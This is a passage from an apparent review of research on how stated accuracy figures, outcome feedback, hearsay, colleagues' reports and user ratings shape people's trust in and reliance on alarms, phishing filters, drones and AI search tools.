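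Adding that the model was correct 5 out of 10 times removed the effect. Participants then followed the model about 10 per cent less than when they saw only the percentage, and no more than when they saw no figure. Many had apparently taken the percentage as a sign of quality without working out what it implied. A stated percentage does not always have this effect. Yin and colleagues found that claims of 60 and 70 per cent had about the same effect as no claim.

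In *How Stated Accuracy of an AI System and Analogies to Explain Accuracy*, He, Buijsman and Gadiraju (2023) tried to make a percentage easier to understand by comparing it with something familiar. Their 281 participants decided whether to approve ten loan applications, first alone and then with an AI system's advice. One group saw only the advice, and a second also read that the system was 75 per cent accurate. A third group read that figure and were told it was about as reliable as the five-day weather forecast, the AstraZeneca vaccine against covid or the punctuality of French trains.

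The figure of 75 per cent did not detectably change reliance or trust. This fits the 2019 results, in which a claim of 70 per cent had no clear effect before feedback but a claim of 90 per cent did. The analogies did not change reliance either, and people who read them made correct decisions 48 per cent of the time, compared with 54 to 55 per cent in the other groups.

He and colleagues conclude that familiar analogies can make a stated accuracy easier to understand, but their evidence for this is weak. Participants given analogies did not rate their understanding of the system higher than the other groups did. Among those given analogies, people who knew the subject of their analogy well reported better understanding than the rest, but the study did not test whether they actually understood the system better. In a follow-up, 248 people worked with all three analogies in turn and relied on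 the system equally with each. Everyone saw analogies, so the follow-up did not test whether having one is better than having none.

The researchers think their participants overestimated their own skill. That would fit the idea that people compare a model with themselves, since participants in the loan task had no score of their own to compare with the system's. They averaged 52 per cent, while the system was right in seven of the ten cases. But participants erred about as often by accepting bad advice as by rejecting good advice.

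A more recent paper, *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), found a similar shortfall. Participants read that an AI system had been right about 76 per cent of the time. Seeing its answers raised their accuracy from 37.0 to 49.8 per cent, and explanations did not raise it further. The test statistics imply that only 27 people took part, but the gap of about 26 percentage points between their accuracy and the system's is wide.

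### Figures for particular cases

Users cannot tell from an overall accuracy which predictions to follow. If it raises their trust in general, they will probably accept more right answers and more wrong ones. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) reports this pattern across several tasks. People with the highest trust ratings accepted wrong advice most often, and those with low ratings rejected correct advice most often.

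Behzad, Gurney and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Predictions*, compared giving users an AI system's overall accuracy with giving them figures for particular cases. After ten practice cases, 272 people judged whether 40 individuals earned more than $80,000 a year. One group worked alone, and the others saw predictions from a system that was right 80 per cent of the time. Some saw only the predictions, and some were also told the system's overall accuracy before they started. Others saw either the system's confidence in each prediction or its accuracy for similar individuals along with its overall accuracy.

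The table shows how the added information changed the odds that people followed a prediction, compared with seeing the prediction alone. Odds are the chance of following it divided by the chance of not following it. When the system was wrong, the case figure was below 80 per cent half the time, which was a useful warning, and misleadingly high the other half.

| Added information | Prediction right | Prediction wrong, low case figure | Prediction wrong, high case figure |
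|---|---|---|---|
| Overall accuracy only | × 1.3 | × 1.4 (not significant) | × 1.3 (not significant) |
| Confidence in each prediction | × 2.1 | × 0.6 | × 2.8 |
| Accuracy for similar individuals | × 2.2 | × 0.6 | × 1.9 |

The overall accuracy figure seems to have raised reliance by about the same amount whether the system was right or wrong, although the increase for wrong predictions could be due to chance. Participants learned after every decision whether they had been correct, so they could see for themselves how well it performed, but the figure still made them follow the system somewhat more.

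People made more accurate decisions when they saw figures specific to the case. Those who saw confidence scores made 82.5 per cent of their decisions correctly, and those who saw the accuracy for similar individuals 81.5 per cent, compared with 78.0 per cent for people working alone. Those who saw only the overall accuracy reached 79.6 per cent, which was not significantly better than working alone. Behzad and colleagues suggest that accuracy for similar individuals calibrates people slightly better than confidence scores do, but the differences between those two groups were not significant either.

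Confidence scores had almost no effect on reliance in Rechkemmer and Yin's experiment, probably because each participant saw either only low scores or only high ones. Behzad and colleagues' participants saw both, so they could use the scores to decide which predictions to accept.

Such figures help less the more often they mislead. When the system gave a wrong answer with high confidence, people who saw the confidence score were more likely to accept the answer than people who saw only the prediction.

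## Alarms and phishing filters: being told the reliability against experiencing it

An accuracy figure combines two kinds of mistake, and the difference between them matters a great deal for an alarm. A smoke detector can go off when there is no fire (a *false alarm*) or stay silent when there is one (a *miss*). The household hears every false alarm but may not learn of a miss until the room fills with smoke.

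Designers usually accept many false alarms to avoid misses. They set the threshold so low that the system reacts to the slightest deviation, and most of its alarms are then false. *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation* calls this the *fail-safe approach*.

Even a very good detector gives mostly false alarms if the danger is rare. Suppose it catches 99 per cent of fires and goes off in 1 per cent of cases where there is no fire. If one case in 1,000 is a fire, 100,000 cases will produce 99 true alarms and 999 false ones. The maker can truthfully call the detector 99 per cent accurate, even though about ten in eleven of the alarms its owner hears are false.

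Real systems can be less reliable. For *The Impacts of Systematic False Alarms* (2024), experts reviewed 315 alerts that an air traffic system in West Africa had issued over 11 months about possible conflicts between aircraft. They classified 313 as false.

### The cry-wolf effect

People who have experienced many false alarms tend to respond to later alarms less often and more slowly, which researchers call the *cry-wolf effect*. *Human Probability Matching Behaviour In Response To Alarms Of Varying Reliability* (Bliss, Gilson and Deaton, 1995) measured this effect in 138 students who had to react to alarms while doing a demanding motor task. Either 25, 50 or 75 per cent of the alarms were true. About 90 per cent of the students responded to roughly the same share of alarms as were true, a strategy known as *probability matching*. The other 10 per cent responded to all of the alarms or none.

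Probability matching reflects the alarm's record well, but it is a poor way to use that record. If 25 per cent of alarms are true and a student responds to a random 25 per cent of them, she will be right 62.5 per cent of the time (0.25 × 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.75), compared with 75 per cent if she ignored every alarm.

Being right most often is not always the aim, however, because a miss can cost far more than a wasted response. If a correct decision costs nothing, responding is worthwhile when

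share of true alarms > cost of a needless response ÷ (cost of a needless response + cost of ignoring a true alarm)

If ignoring a fire is 99 times as bad as checking an empty kitchen, people should respond even when only 2 per cent of alarms are true. Someone who ignores such an alarm may judge its reliability accurately and still be making a serious mistake.

Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek (2014), in *Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms*, examined individual behaviour more closely. In their first experiment, 56 students ran a simulated chemical plant while also doing an arithmetic task. A red light marked a container as faulty and a green light marked it as good, and the students decided whether to send it for reworking. In every condition, the system caught 80 per cent of the faulty containers and wrongly flagged 40 per cent of the good ones. The researchers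 varied only how common faults were. When about one container in 19 was faulty, 10 per cent of the alarms were true, and when about four in five were faulty, 90 per cent of the alarms were true.

The average response rates rose with the share of true alarms, much as probability matching would predict, but individual students used very different strategies. Of the 35 students who worked with 10, 30 or 50 per cent true alarms, 16 ignored at least nine alarms in ten by the second half of the experiment. Another 16 responded to some and ignored others, and three responded to practically all of them. Across the whole experiment, 35 of the 56 students (62.5 per cent) used an all-or-none strategy, compared with 10 per cent in the 1995 study. These students had practised with feedback, read the alarm's exact record and earned points for correct decisions, which may have made the better strategy easier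 to find.

### Checking an alarm before responding

The students in that first experiment could not check an alarm. In the second, 80 new students could inspect a container before deciding, though this took about eight seconds away from their other task. The cry-wolf effect almost disappeared. Even when only 10 per cent of the alarms were true, students checked most of them, and no student ignored 90 per cent of them.

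The students with the least reliable alarm made better decisions than those with the most reliable one. When 10 per cent of alarms were true, students responded correctly to 98 per cent of them, compared with 87 per cent when 90 per cent were true. Students with the more reliable alarm did worse because they often believed it without checking. People who don't trust a system can therefore still benefit from it if they can check for themselves.

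A longer check, of about 14 seconds, made little difference in a third experiment, but more work did. When Manzey and colleagues added another task in the fourth experiment, three of the 12 students whose alarms were true 10 per cent of the time ignored more than nine in ten alarms.

Misses affected behaviour too. In the second experiment, students almost never checked a green light when 98 per cent of green lights were correct, but they checked about 40 per cent of them when 93 per cent were correct. With the extra task, they checked only about 9 per cent at the lower reliability.

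People do not always respond more often to more reliable alarms. *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?* reports that participants looking for hazards in road scenes ignored warning sounds of both high and low reliability. They could see the road themselves, so they may have had little use for the warnings.

### Hearsay about an alarm

If false alarms teach people to ignore an alarm, a favourable report might persuade them to respond again. James Bliss, Mariea Dunn and Bruce Fuller tested this in 1995 with three groups of 20 students. They told one group, the "hearsay" group, that false alarms would be rarer than they were. The claim changed how these students responded, although their own experience contradicted it.

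People can detect such a contradiction more easily if they keep count. Suppose the experimenter says that three in four alarms are true, when only half are. Someone who tallied the first 20 alarms would find about 10 true ones instead of 15, and would have good reason to doubt the experimenter's figure. Someone busy with another task may remember only that some alarms were true and some were false, which is consistent with both figures.

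An experiment with 20 people in each group can't measure the strength of such an effect precisely, because a comparison between two groups has a margin of error of about 0.6 standard deviations. *Dual-Task Performance as a Function of Individual Alarm Validity*, a 1996 experiment with 100 students, gives some support for the effect. Students given information in advance about the alarm system's reliability responded more often than those who were not. Students who could see whether each alarm was valid responded less often but more appropriately.

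What people hear about a system can make their beliefs about its reliability less accurate and still improve their decisions. If 5 per cent of alarms are true and ignoring a true one would be disastrous, a person who believes a false claim that half are true will respond as she should. But she may stop believing what she hears about alarms once she finds out the claim was false.

### False claims over several days

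Barg-Walkow and Rogers (2016), in *The Effect of Incorrect Reliability Information on Expectations, Perceptions, and Use*, studied the effect of such claims over longer periods, two days in one experiment and four in another. Their participants did two tasks at once with the help of automation that was 75 per cent reliable. The researchers described it as 60, 75 or 90 per cent reliable.

At the start, people expected what they had been told. After the first day, experience had roughly corrected the overestimates of those told 90 per cent, and their estimates no longer differed detectably from the true figure. Those told 60 per cent kept underestimating the automation until the end of each experiment.

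Similarly, in the speed-dating experiments by Yin and colleagues, a poor record removed most of a claim's effect but a perfect record did not, possibly because errors stand out more than successes. Each error contradicts a claim of 90 per cent but seems to confirm a claim of 60 per cent, so a user who mainly notices errors will correct only the higher claim.

The claims made little difference to how much people used the automation, and use generally stayed the same or increased with experience. This is the reverse of what the hearsay experiment would suggest. The lasting harm was therefore to people's opinion of the automation, and the researchers detected none to their reliance on it.

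Another project from the Georgia Institute of Technology suggests that timing may be part of the explanation. In *Understanding Technology Acceptance*, Mayer, Rogers and Fisk (2009) asked 53 students how often they expected automated systems to work as intended. The students then heard either a favourable or an unfavourable description of an automated warehouse system, covering its maker, technology, testing and likely performance. Expectations rose from 90 to 95 per cent after the favourable description and fell from 87 to 72 per cent after the unfavourable one.

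In later experiments, participants heard descriptions of this kind before using automated systems. The descriptions affected how much people depended on the automation. This effect lasted through some early successes and failures but apparently disappeared as people gained experience. A short experiment can therefore show an effect that a longer one would not.

### The description-experience gap

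People make systematically different choices when they read the probabilities than when they have to learn them from outcomes. Researchers who study decision-making call this the *description-experience gap*.

The best-known cases involve rare events. People who read that a gamble has a 5 per cent chance of a large loss tend to give that loss more weight than its probability warrants, while people who learn by trying the gamble tend to give it too little. This is partly because someone who tries the gamble ten times has about a 60 per cent chance of never seeing the loss (0.95 to the power of ten), so it may play no part in her decision.

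The same thing can happen with an email filter that lets through one dangerous message in a thousand. A user may work with it for months without seeing an error, so a warning in the manual would give her information she could not get from experience.

By contrast, anyone who uses a filter that is wrong four times in ten will soon encounter its errors, but may not recognise them. A *phishing* email imitates a message from a bank, employer or other trusted sender to steal information. If the filter labels such an email as genuine and the user believes it, she has experienced an error without knowing it.

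### Describing a phishing filter or giving feedback

*The description-experience gap in the effect of warning reliability on user trust* (Chen, Mishler and colleagues, 2018) reports two experiments in which participants looked for phishing emails with the help of an automated detection system. The researchers separated description from feedback by varying whether they described the system's reliability and whether participants received feedback. They also varied how reliable the system was and how hard the emails were to judge.

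"Experience" has a narrower meaning here than "direct experience" does in the route-planner studies. In *Human Trust in Automation in a Phishing Context*, a 2016 account of this research, Chen, Proctor and Li equate it with feedback on participants' choices. People without feedback also used the filter and saw its advice, so the comparison is between using it with and without outcome feedback.

Feedback improved the calibration of people's trust ratings and behaviour. A description of the system's reliability raised trust ratings, but the researchers did not detect a corresponding change in how people used the filter's advice. The higher ratings were not necessarily better calibrated.

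Chen and colleagues conclude that the gap occurs with common events as well as rare ones. Missing a rare error by chance cannot explain this result, because the errors were frequent. A more likely reason is that users learn from feedback which of the filter's answers tend to be wrong, which they cannot learn from a percentage.

In a follow-up experiment, 510 participants recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk each classified 20 emails as phishing or legitimate with recommendations from a filter. The filter was right 60 or 90 per cent of the time, and its errors were either all misses or all false alarms. Some participants read its exact reliability, and some learned immediately after each decision whether they had been correct.

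At 60 per cent reliability, the filter made eight errors in 20 emails. If ten of the emails were phishing, the two kinds of filter would have given these labels:

| Kind of error | Emails labelled phishing | Emails labelled legitimate |
|---|---|---|
| All misses | 2, both correctly | 18, of which 10 correctly |
| All false alarms | 18, of which 10 correctly | 2, both correctly |

A person who reads "60 per cent reliable" cannot tell which row describes her filter. With the first filter, she should believe every warning and check every email it calls legitimate. With the second, she should check every warning and trust the emails it calls legitimate. Feedback on a few emails would begin to show her which filter she has.

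The participants agreed less often with filters that gave false alarms than with filters that missed phishing emails. When the filter was only 60 per cent reliable and all its errors were misses, they agreed with it too often. Feedback reduced this, and trust ratings showed a similar pattern. Feedback and higher reliability also made their decisions more accurate.

The effect of description is less clear. The researchers report that description alone did not affect accuracy, but they also list it among the things that improved performance. Both statements can be true if description helped only when combined with something else, such as feedback. The researchers recommend giving users both description and feedback, as long as the filter is reliable.

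They also recommend that an unreliable filter should err towards false alarms if its designers have to choose. That advice suits an experiment with 20 emails, in which people have time to consider each one. Over thousands of emails, the same design could lead people to ignore the warnings, known as the cry-wolf effect. A filter this unreliable may not be worth having, whichever kind of error it favours, since *Decision-making efficiency with aided information* cites evidence that people may do worse with an aid than without one when it is less than about 70 to 75 per cent reliable.

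*Judging Phishing under Uncertainty*, a survey of 489 people, found that guidance based on features of the particular email was more effective than generic guidance. A warning can also include an explanation. *Can Large Language Models Improve Phishing Defense?* (2025), an experiment with 750 people, found that well-constructed explanations by language models protected users at least as well as handwritten ones.

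### Why talk changed behaviour in one case and not in the other

The hearsay about alarms changed what students did, while the description of the phishing filter changed only what people said about it. However, the students heard a claim that was too favourable, whereas the phishing participants read the filter's actual reliability. An exaggerated claim pushes everyone towards responding. An accurate description should make people follow a 90 per cent reliable filter more and a 60 per cent reliable filter less, so an average over the two could hide both changes.

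The tasks also gave people different information to base their decisions on. With an alarm, the user often knows only that it has gone off. If she cannot check it, she has to rely on her general view of the system, which can change with what others say. With an email, she can judge the sender, links and wording for herself, so she may accept that the filter is 90 per cent reliable and still reject its advice about a message that looks genuine to her.

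Workload probably increases the influence of hearsay, because people with a second task have less attention for checking alarms or counting errors. In Manzey and colleagues' fourth experiment, students with more to do checked less, which supports the point about checking. But workload can't be the whole explanation, because Barg-Walkow and Rogers also gave people two tasks at once, and their false claims about reliability hardly affected use.

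How visible the errors are may matter more. Freel et al. (2025), who studied false positives by an AI image classifier, note that some studies find trust falls by a similar amount after any noticeable error, while others find that the effect depends on how easily people detect the error and how they interpret it. A false fire alarm is obvious once someone has checked the kitchen, but a phishing email that the filter lets through looks like any other email. This would explain why people agreed too readily with the miss-prone filter until feedback exposed its mistakes.

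Phishing participants who received feedback after every decision could also connect each error with the email in front of them, while someone who learns only later that an alarm was false has to remember which alarm it was and how she responded. No experiment here varied the truth of the claim, the workload and the feedback together, so their separate effects remain uncertain.

Outside the laboratory, email users seldom get such feedback. Someone who deletes a genuine message because the filter flagged it may never learn that it was genuine, and someone who falls for a phishing email may realize it weeks later, after forgetting that the filter hadn't flagged it.

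## Drones and teammates: how a colleague's report changes trust

People who get little feedback of their own from an automated system can learn from someone else's experience. An office worker who has never caught her email filter making a mistake may hear about one from a colleague, which gives her part of that experience without having to deal with the mistake herself. In most of the experiments so far, people received indirect information only once, before they used the system, and it came from strangers or researchers. Colleagues keep talking while they use a system, and what they say changes as they learn more about it.

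Guo, Yang and Shi (2023), in *Enabling Team of Teams*, studied this kind of exchange with 15 pairs of people who searched for threats with two drones. According to *TIP* (2023), another account of the same experiment, one drone was right 90 per cent of the time and the other 60 per cent. Participants had first practised with a drone that was right 80 per cent of the time. The experiment had 15 sessions of ten locations each. In each session, the two members of a pair worked with different drones, then rated their trust and told each other their scores.

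If errors occur at random, the better drone will get more of the ten locations right than the worse one in about 92% of sessions. A teammate's score could therefore be good evidence about a drone other than the one the listener had just used.

### Counting good and bad experience

The researchers wanted a model to predict each person's trust from both sources. They borrowed the basic idea from *reputation systems*, which help people or computer programs decide whom to deal with when they have little experience of each other. One of these, the Beta reputation system, counts good and bad transactions. In its simplest form, a seller's score is the number of good transactions plus one, divided by the total plus two. A seller with eight good transactions and two bad ones scores 0.75, and a seller with no record scores 0.5. Another system, FIRE, lets software agents combine their own dealings with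 reports from witnesses.

Guo and Yang (2020), in *Modeling and Predicting Trust Dynamics in Human-Robot Teaming*, had already applied this counting to direct experience. In their model, trust follows a *Beta distribution*, a curve over the values from 0 to 1 whose shape depends on two numbers. Call them a, for accumulated good experience, and b, for accumulated bad experience. The predicted trust is the average of the distribution:

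trust = a ÷ (a + b)

Someone with a = 6 and b = 4 has a trust of 0.6, and so does someone with a = 60 and b = 40. But the second person's trust is based on much more experience, so one more success or failure will hardly change it.

The 2023 model adds a rule for reports. After using a drone, a person updates both numbers:

a increases by s × successes, and b increases by f × failures

After hearing a teammate's score, she updates only one of them. If the score is higher than her own trust,

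a increases by s′ × trust in the teammate × (reported score − own trust)

If it is lower,

b increases by f′ × trust in the teammate × (own trust − reported score)

The weights s, f, s′ and f′ differ from person to person. A report has a larger effect the further it is from what the listener already thinks and the more she trusts the teammate.

The numbers in the table below are invented. In each row the person starts with a = 6 and b = 4, so her trust is 0.60. Her trust in the teammate is 0.8. The weights are 0.2 for a success, 0.5 for a failure, 5 for a higher report and 10 for a lower one.

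| What happens | Added to a | Added to b | New trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| She uses the drone, which is right 9 times and wrong once | 9 × 0.2 = 1.8 | 1 × 0.5 = 0.5 | 7.8 ÷ 12.3 = 0.63 |
| The teammate reports 0.9 | 5 × 0.8 × 0.3 = 1.2 | 0 | 7.2 ÷ 11.2 = 0.64 |
| The teammate reports 0.3 | 0 | 10 × 0.8 × 0.3 = 2.4 | 6 ÷ 12.4 = 0.48 |

Reports lose influence as experience accumulates. After ten sessions like the one in the first row, a is 24 and b is 9, so her trust is 0.73. A report 0.3 below this would lower it by about 0.05, compared with 0.12 at the start. This resembles the attenuation in the route-planner experiments, but here it follows from the arithmetic and would happen with any kind of evidence. The model gives direct experience no special authority, so someone who had heard many reports before using the drone would be just as slow to learn from her own use of it.

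The model also assumes that people can tell a success from a failure. The students who judged London routes could not, so the model could have counted only the endorsements in their case.

### Agreement without accuracy

Even unlimited experience need not lead to good calibration. Guo and Yang show that if a system's reliability r stays constant and people learn only from using it, their trust approaches

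r × s ÷ (r × s + (1 − r) × f)

This equals r only if successes and failures have equal weight, or if the system is always right or always wrong. Guo and Yang found that failures weighed more for most people. With the invented weights above, trust would settle at 0.78 for a drone that is right 90 per cent of the time and at 0.38 for one that is right 60 per cent. If we read trust as an expected success rate, both values are too low.

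A teammate's report corrects a user's misjudgment of a drone only if the teammate judges the drone more accurately. In the 2023 model, a report has no effect when it matches what the listener already thinks, so two people who both give a score of 0.5 to a drone that is right 90 per cent of the time will not correct each other. Their agreement may even make them more confident in that score, though the model does not include this effect.

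Exchanging scores should usually bring teammates' trust closer together, since each report pulls the listener towards the speaker. Renata and Lee, in *Modeling Automation Trust Diffusion in Teams*, question whether this continues over longer periods, noting that studies of trust in teams typically last only hours or days. In their simulation, team members took turns talking and also had their own experiences with the automation. Their trust did not settle at similar levels, and small early differences could lead to quite different outcomes. The researchers report that this is consistent with data from human teams. They have long space missions in mind, where a crew's levels of trust could diverge over months.

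### How well the drone model fits

Guo and colleagues compared their model with a simpler one that used only direct experience. They measured the *root-mean-square error*, which is the square root of the average squared gap between predicted and reported trust. On a scale from 0 to 1, the full model's error was 0.057 for one drone and 0.082 for the other, compared with 0.085 and 0.107 for the simpler model. Including teammates' reports therefore reduced the error by about a third for one drone and about a quarter for the other.

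Part of that improvement is automatic, because a model with more parameters nearly always fits better, even if the extra ones capture nothing real. The full model fits each person's ratings with six parameters (the two starting counts and the four weights), and the simpler model uses four. In an ordinary regression on 15 ratings, two useless parameters would reduce the error by about 10 per cent. The actual reductions were well above that, so the reports probably did help to predict trust.

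The simpler model was also easy to outperform. It uses only direct experience, so when a participant had not used a drone in a session, it predicts that her trust in that drone stayed the same. But she had just heard a new score from someone who had used it. The finding that people take such reports into account is useful but not very surprising, since the participant had no other new information about the drone.

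Guo and colleagues scored their model on the same ratings they had used to fit it. A stricter test would predict the ratings of people whose data had no part in the fitting. The 2020 study by Guo and Yang came closer to this. In it, 39 people monitored images from simulated drones and rated their trust after each of 100 trials. The researchers left out one person at a time, estimated typical weights from the other 38, and adjusted them with some of the left-out person's ratings. The error was 0.072. This can't be compared directly with the figures for the two-drone experiment, because the task and the people were different, but it is better evidence that the counting idea generalises.

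The model fits some people poorly. *TIP* reports large errors for participants whose trust kept swinging up and down. This is expected because the model's counts only grow, so each new event should matter less than the one before. Guo and Yang had also found such "oscillators", along with a group they called "disbelievers".

The model also assumes that teammates report their trust honestly and that trust is a single quantity. Both assumptions are reasonable in a laboratory where two strangers exchange numbers about a drone. But at work, a colleague who persuaded the company to buy a system has a reason to praise it. A single trust score, like a single reliability figure, also does not show whether a drone tends to miss threats or to give false alarms.

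These results don't show whether direct experience outweighs a teammate's report. The scores came from people who had really used the drones, so what a participant heard and what she later saw would mostly have agreed. To find out which matters more, an experimenter would have to make them disagree, for example by giving the teammate a script. *Less Trust, More Mirroring Words* (2025) used a design of this kind, in which 42 participants worked with an AI system and a teammate who secretly belonged to the research team and had learned to express high, neutral or low trust in the system. However, the study mainly examines how the spread of trust shows up in people's choice of words.

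### When one person's judgement is the next person's evidence

A colleague's opinion is a judgement based on other evidence, some of which may itself be hearsay. The Trustworthiness Assessment Model, from *How do we assess the trustworthiness of AI*, describes how one person forms a judgement and how that judgement reaches others.

In the first step, a user can judge a system accurately only if relevant cues are available and she notices them and uses them well. A log of a drone's last 150 searches would be a relevant cue, but it doesn't help if the manufacturer keeps it secret, if users never open it, or if they take "95 per cent of locations correct" to mean that the drone finds 95 per cent of threats.

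In the paper's example, two people, Alice and Bob, judge the same system. Bob relies partly on a colleague's testimony, which in this case is unrelated to the system's accuracy. The researchers add that testimony is sometimes relevant, but a well-founded opinion can sound the same to Bob as an unfounded one.

For the second step, the model distinguishes between *primary cues*, which come from the system itself, and *secondary cues*, which come from other people's assessments of it. A developer tests a system and passes some of the results to a certification body, which issues a label. A manager sees the label and recommends the system, and an employee notices that her team seems happy with it. Each of them saves the next a lot of work. But if the developer measured several kinds of error and passed on only the overall accuracy, nobody further along can recover the rest.

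Such a chain can weaken quickly. Suppose, for example, that the first person's judgement of various systems correlates 0.7 with how good they really are. The second person judges only by what the first one says, and the third only by what the second one says, and each one's judgement correlates 0.7 with that of the person before. If each adds only random error, the third person's judgement correlates only 0.34 with the systems' real quality (0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7). Someone who hears from all three has also learned less than she may think, because all their opinions derive from the first person's.

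A secondary cue can be false because the speaker lied, as in the Volkswagen emissions scandal, or was mistaken. It can also mislead when the speaker is honest and right. For example, a system might recognise melanoma, a skin cancer, with 95 per cent accuracy on light skin and 80 per cent on dark skin. A user with light skin who wants at least 90 per cent accuracy can truthfully say that the system meets her standard, but a user with dark skin and the same standard should not rely on her report. People's standards also differ. A novice may be right to welcome a diagnostic system with 85 per cent accuracy, while an expert who is more accurate than that without help would want 95 per cent.

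The drone model leaves most of this out. It weights a report by how much the listener trusts the teammate, which is not the same as how much the teammate knows or how similar their needs are. However, Guo and colleagues tested their equations on data, while the Trustworthiness Assessment Model is a conceptual framework that its creators have yet to test as a whole.

### What gets lost in retelling

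The drone teams passed on a number, which is hard to garble, but ordinary conversation is less exact. In *What People Tell Other People About New Technologies*, Hoeken and Strick (2021) gave people a short text about a new way to make food last longer and asked them to write down what they would tell someone they knew. Everyone read the same three benefits and three risks, but for some the technology was irradiation, which people tend to dislike, and for others it was high-pressure pasteurization, which they tend to like. The information came either from the Dutch food safety authority or from Nestlé, which people trusted less.

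In the first experiment, 204 people, mostly students, were asked about advantages and disadvantages, but they passed on only about three of the six points. They mentioned an average of 1.6 risks for irradiation and 1.1 for pasteurization, although they had read about the same risks for both. The number of benefits they mentioned hardly differed, and the results were also similar for the two organisations.

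In the second experiment, an older and more varied group of 196 people were asked to answer a friend who had heard of the technology. They passed on an average of one point out of six, and 38 per cent mentioned no benefit or risk. This time the source affected the tone, which was 0.2 points more favourable on a three-point scale when the food authority backed the technology than when Nestlé did, though this result was only just significant. Messages about pasteurization were again more favourable than those about irradiation.

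These effects are small, and the loss of information is much more striking than the bias. A listener would seldom have heard a badly distorted account. More often, she would have heard a slightly positive or negative one that contained almost nothing to help her judge the technology.

The bias may grow as a message passes from person to person. Hoeken and Strick describe a 2015 experiment by Moussaïd and colleagues, in which information about an antibacterial agent passed through 15 chains of about ten people each. The messages became shorter and less accurate, and the share of negative statements rose. People tended to drop the agent's benefits if they already thought it was risky, and its harms if they did not. In their own study, Hoeken and Strick found that benefits survived better than risks, but they suspect this was because their text listed the benefits first and one benefit more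 or less repeated the purpose of the technology.

In a 2018 study by Jagiello and Hills, people passed messages about nuclear energy or food additives along chains of eight. In some chains, the sixth person received the original documents along with the distorted message, but this did not undo the distortion. The documents were also second-hand information, and nobody in the chain had any experience of the technology that could contradict what they had heard, so the study does not show that hearsay resists correction by direct experience. Someone who uses a drone or an email filter every day is in a better position to notice that a story about it is wrong.

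### Ratings and peers in AI search

A rating reduces a user's report to approval or disapproval. In *Human Trust in AI Search* (2025), Li and Aral tested ratings as part of a larger experiment with 4,927 American adults. Participants read answers that Google's AI search had given to nine questions, on topics such as gun control, inflation and vaccines. Some participants also saw the percentage of users who had supposedly found each answer helpful. The researchers drew this figure at random, from 65 to 95 per cent for a positive rating and from 5 to 35 per cent for a negative one.

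People trusted answers with negative ratings less than answers with positive ones, and were less willing to share them. The difference in trust was significant for seven of the nine topics, all except immigration and healthcare. The ratings were random, so they were unrelated to the quality of the answers. The same answer cannot deserve both levels of trust, so the ratings must have made some people's calibration worse. The experiment compares positive ratings with negative ones, as de Vries and Midden did with majority and minority endorsements, so the difference alone does not show whether praise or criticism had the larger effect.

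Participants could read the whole answer and still let the rating influence them. This fits the finding that consistent routes weakened the effect of an endorsement, because readers who see one answer to each question have no pattern to recognise. Most of them also had no quick way to check whether, say, a tax on the wealthy would raise revenue. Participants who saw ratings clicked on fewer results than those who saw only the AI's answer. Perhaps they relied on the rating instead of looking for themselves, though other additions to the page, such as an explanation of how AI search works, also reduced clicking.

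People using AI search may also want to know who produced the material it summarises. In *SoulSeek*, Shu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built a search tool for RedNote, a Chinese social media platform, that lets users filter posts by *social cues*, such as who wrote a post, its style and how readers responded. A user looking for travel advice can ask for genuine personal experiences and no advertising. A language model then judges how well each post meets these conditions, explains its judgement and writes a report based on the selected posts.

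Ten people used this version and ten used one without social cues, each with two questions of their own. On a five-point scale, the average rating for trustworthiness was 4.55 with social cues and 3.50 without them. People also rated usefulness and the feeling of control higher with social cues. Shu and colleagues report a p-value of 0.0002 for trustworthiness. Ten whole-number ratings cannot average 4.55, so each person apparently gave two, and the test may have treated these as coming from different people. With one observation per person, the p-value would still be about 0.005, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance.

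The cause of the difference is less certain. Some participants said they trusted people in a similar position, such as other consumers or fellow computer science students, more than businesses. Others credited the explanations that came with each match, and users of this version could also reject matches they disagreed with. The social cues concern the posts and their writers, not the AI system, and nobody measured whether the reports were more accurate. Participants noticed that the model gave too much weight to prominent cues, such as professional creators, and overlooked ordinary users. A report built this way could make one group's opinion look like a consensus.

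Colleagues can also affect reliance without changing trust. Kornowicz, Pape and Thommes (2025), in *Would I regret being different?*, asked 245 people in Britain to imagine being new at a consulting firm, where they could get help with a report from an AI tool or a senior analyst. Participants read that either their colleagues or their superior usually chose one of the two. In the story, the new employee followed or ignored this example, and either way the client was disappointed with the report.

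Participants then rated how much they would regret the choice, on a scale from 1 to 5. When others usually asked the analyst, participants expected to regret using AI 1.14 points more than asking the analyst. When others usually used AI, the difference was 0.62 points. There was no detectable difference between examples set by colleagues and those set by the superior, although the data are compatible with a modest one.

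These results measure imagined feelings about a failure that had already happened, not trust or reliance. Still, they suggest a reason to follow colleagues that is unrelated to how good the system is. A new employee who thinks the AI tool would do better than the analyst may still ask the analyst when everyone else does, because a failure would be harder to live with if they alone had used the AI. The researchers also cite a 2018 study by Alexander, Blinder and Zak, in which seeing that others used an algorithm increased adoption more than learning how accurate it was. If people in an office copy one another for such reasons, the number who use a system is a poor guide to how many trust it.

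## Explaining how a system works before or during first use

Users who cannot check a system's results may still be able to learn how it works. In their 2015 paper on route planners, de Vries and colleagues suggest designing systems whose inner workings novices can infer, because this may foster initial trust. The advice goes slightly beyond the evidence from the 2003 London experiment, where a visible rule seems to have prevented the loss of trust that random routes caused rather than created new trust.

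A maker could also tell users how the planner chooses its routes. A driver who reads this in advance has to take the maker's word for it, so the information is indirect. If the planner shows explanations during use, she can compare them with what it does, but often still can't check whether they are true.

An explanation might raise a newcomer's trust before she has seen the system fail, reduce the loss of trust after a failure, or help her tell right advice from wrong. The last effect is useful however good or bad the system is, but the other two are improvements only if the system deserves the trust.

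### Trust before the first mistake

New users often trust an automated aid before anyone has explained it. In three studies reported in *The role of trust in automation reliance* (Dzindolet, Peterson and colleagues, 2003), students at Cameron University used an automated aid to help them decide whether slides of terrain at Fort Sill, a US army base, showed a camouflaged soldier. The students initially considered the aid trustworthy and reliable. Later researchers call the belief that automation works almost flawlessly the *perfect automation schema*. An explanation can do little to raise the trust of people who already hold this belief.

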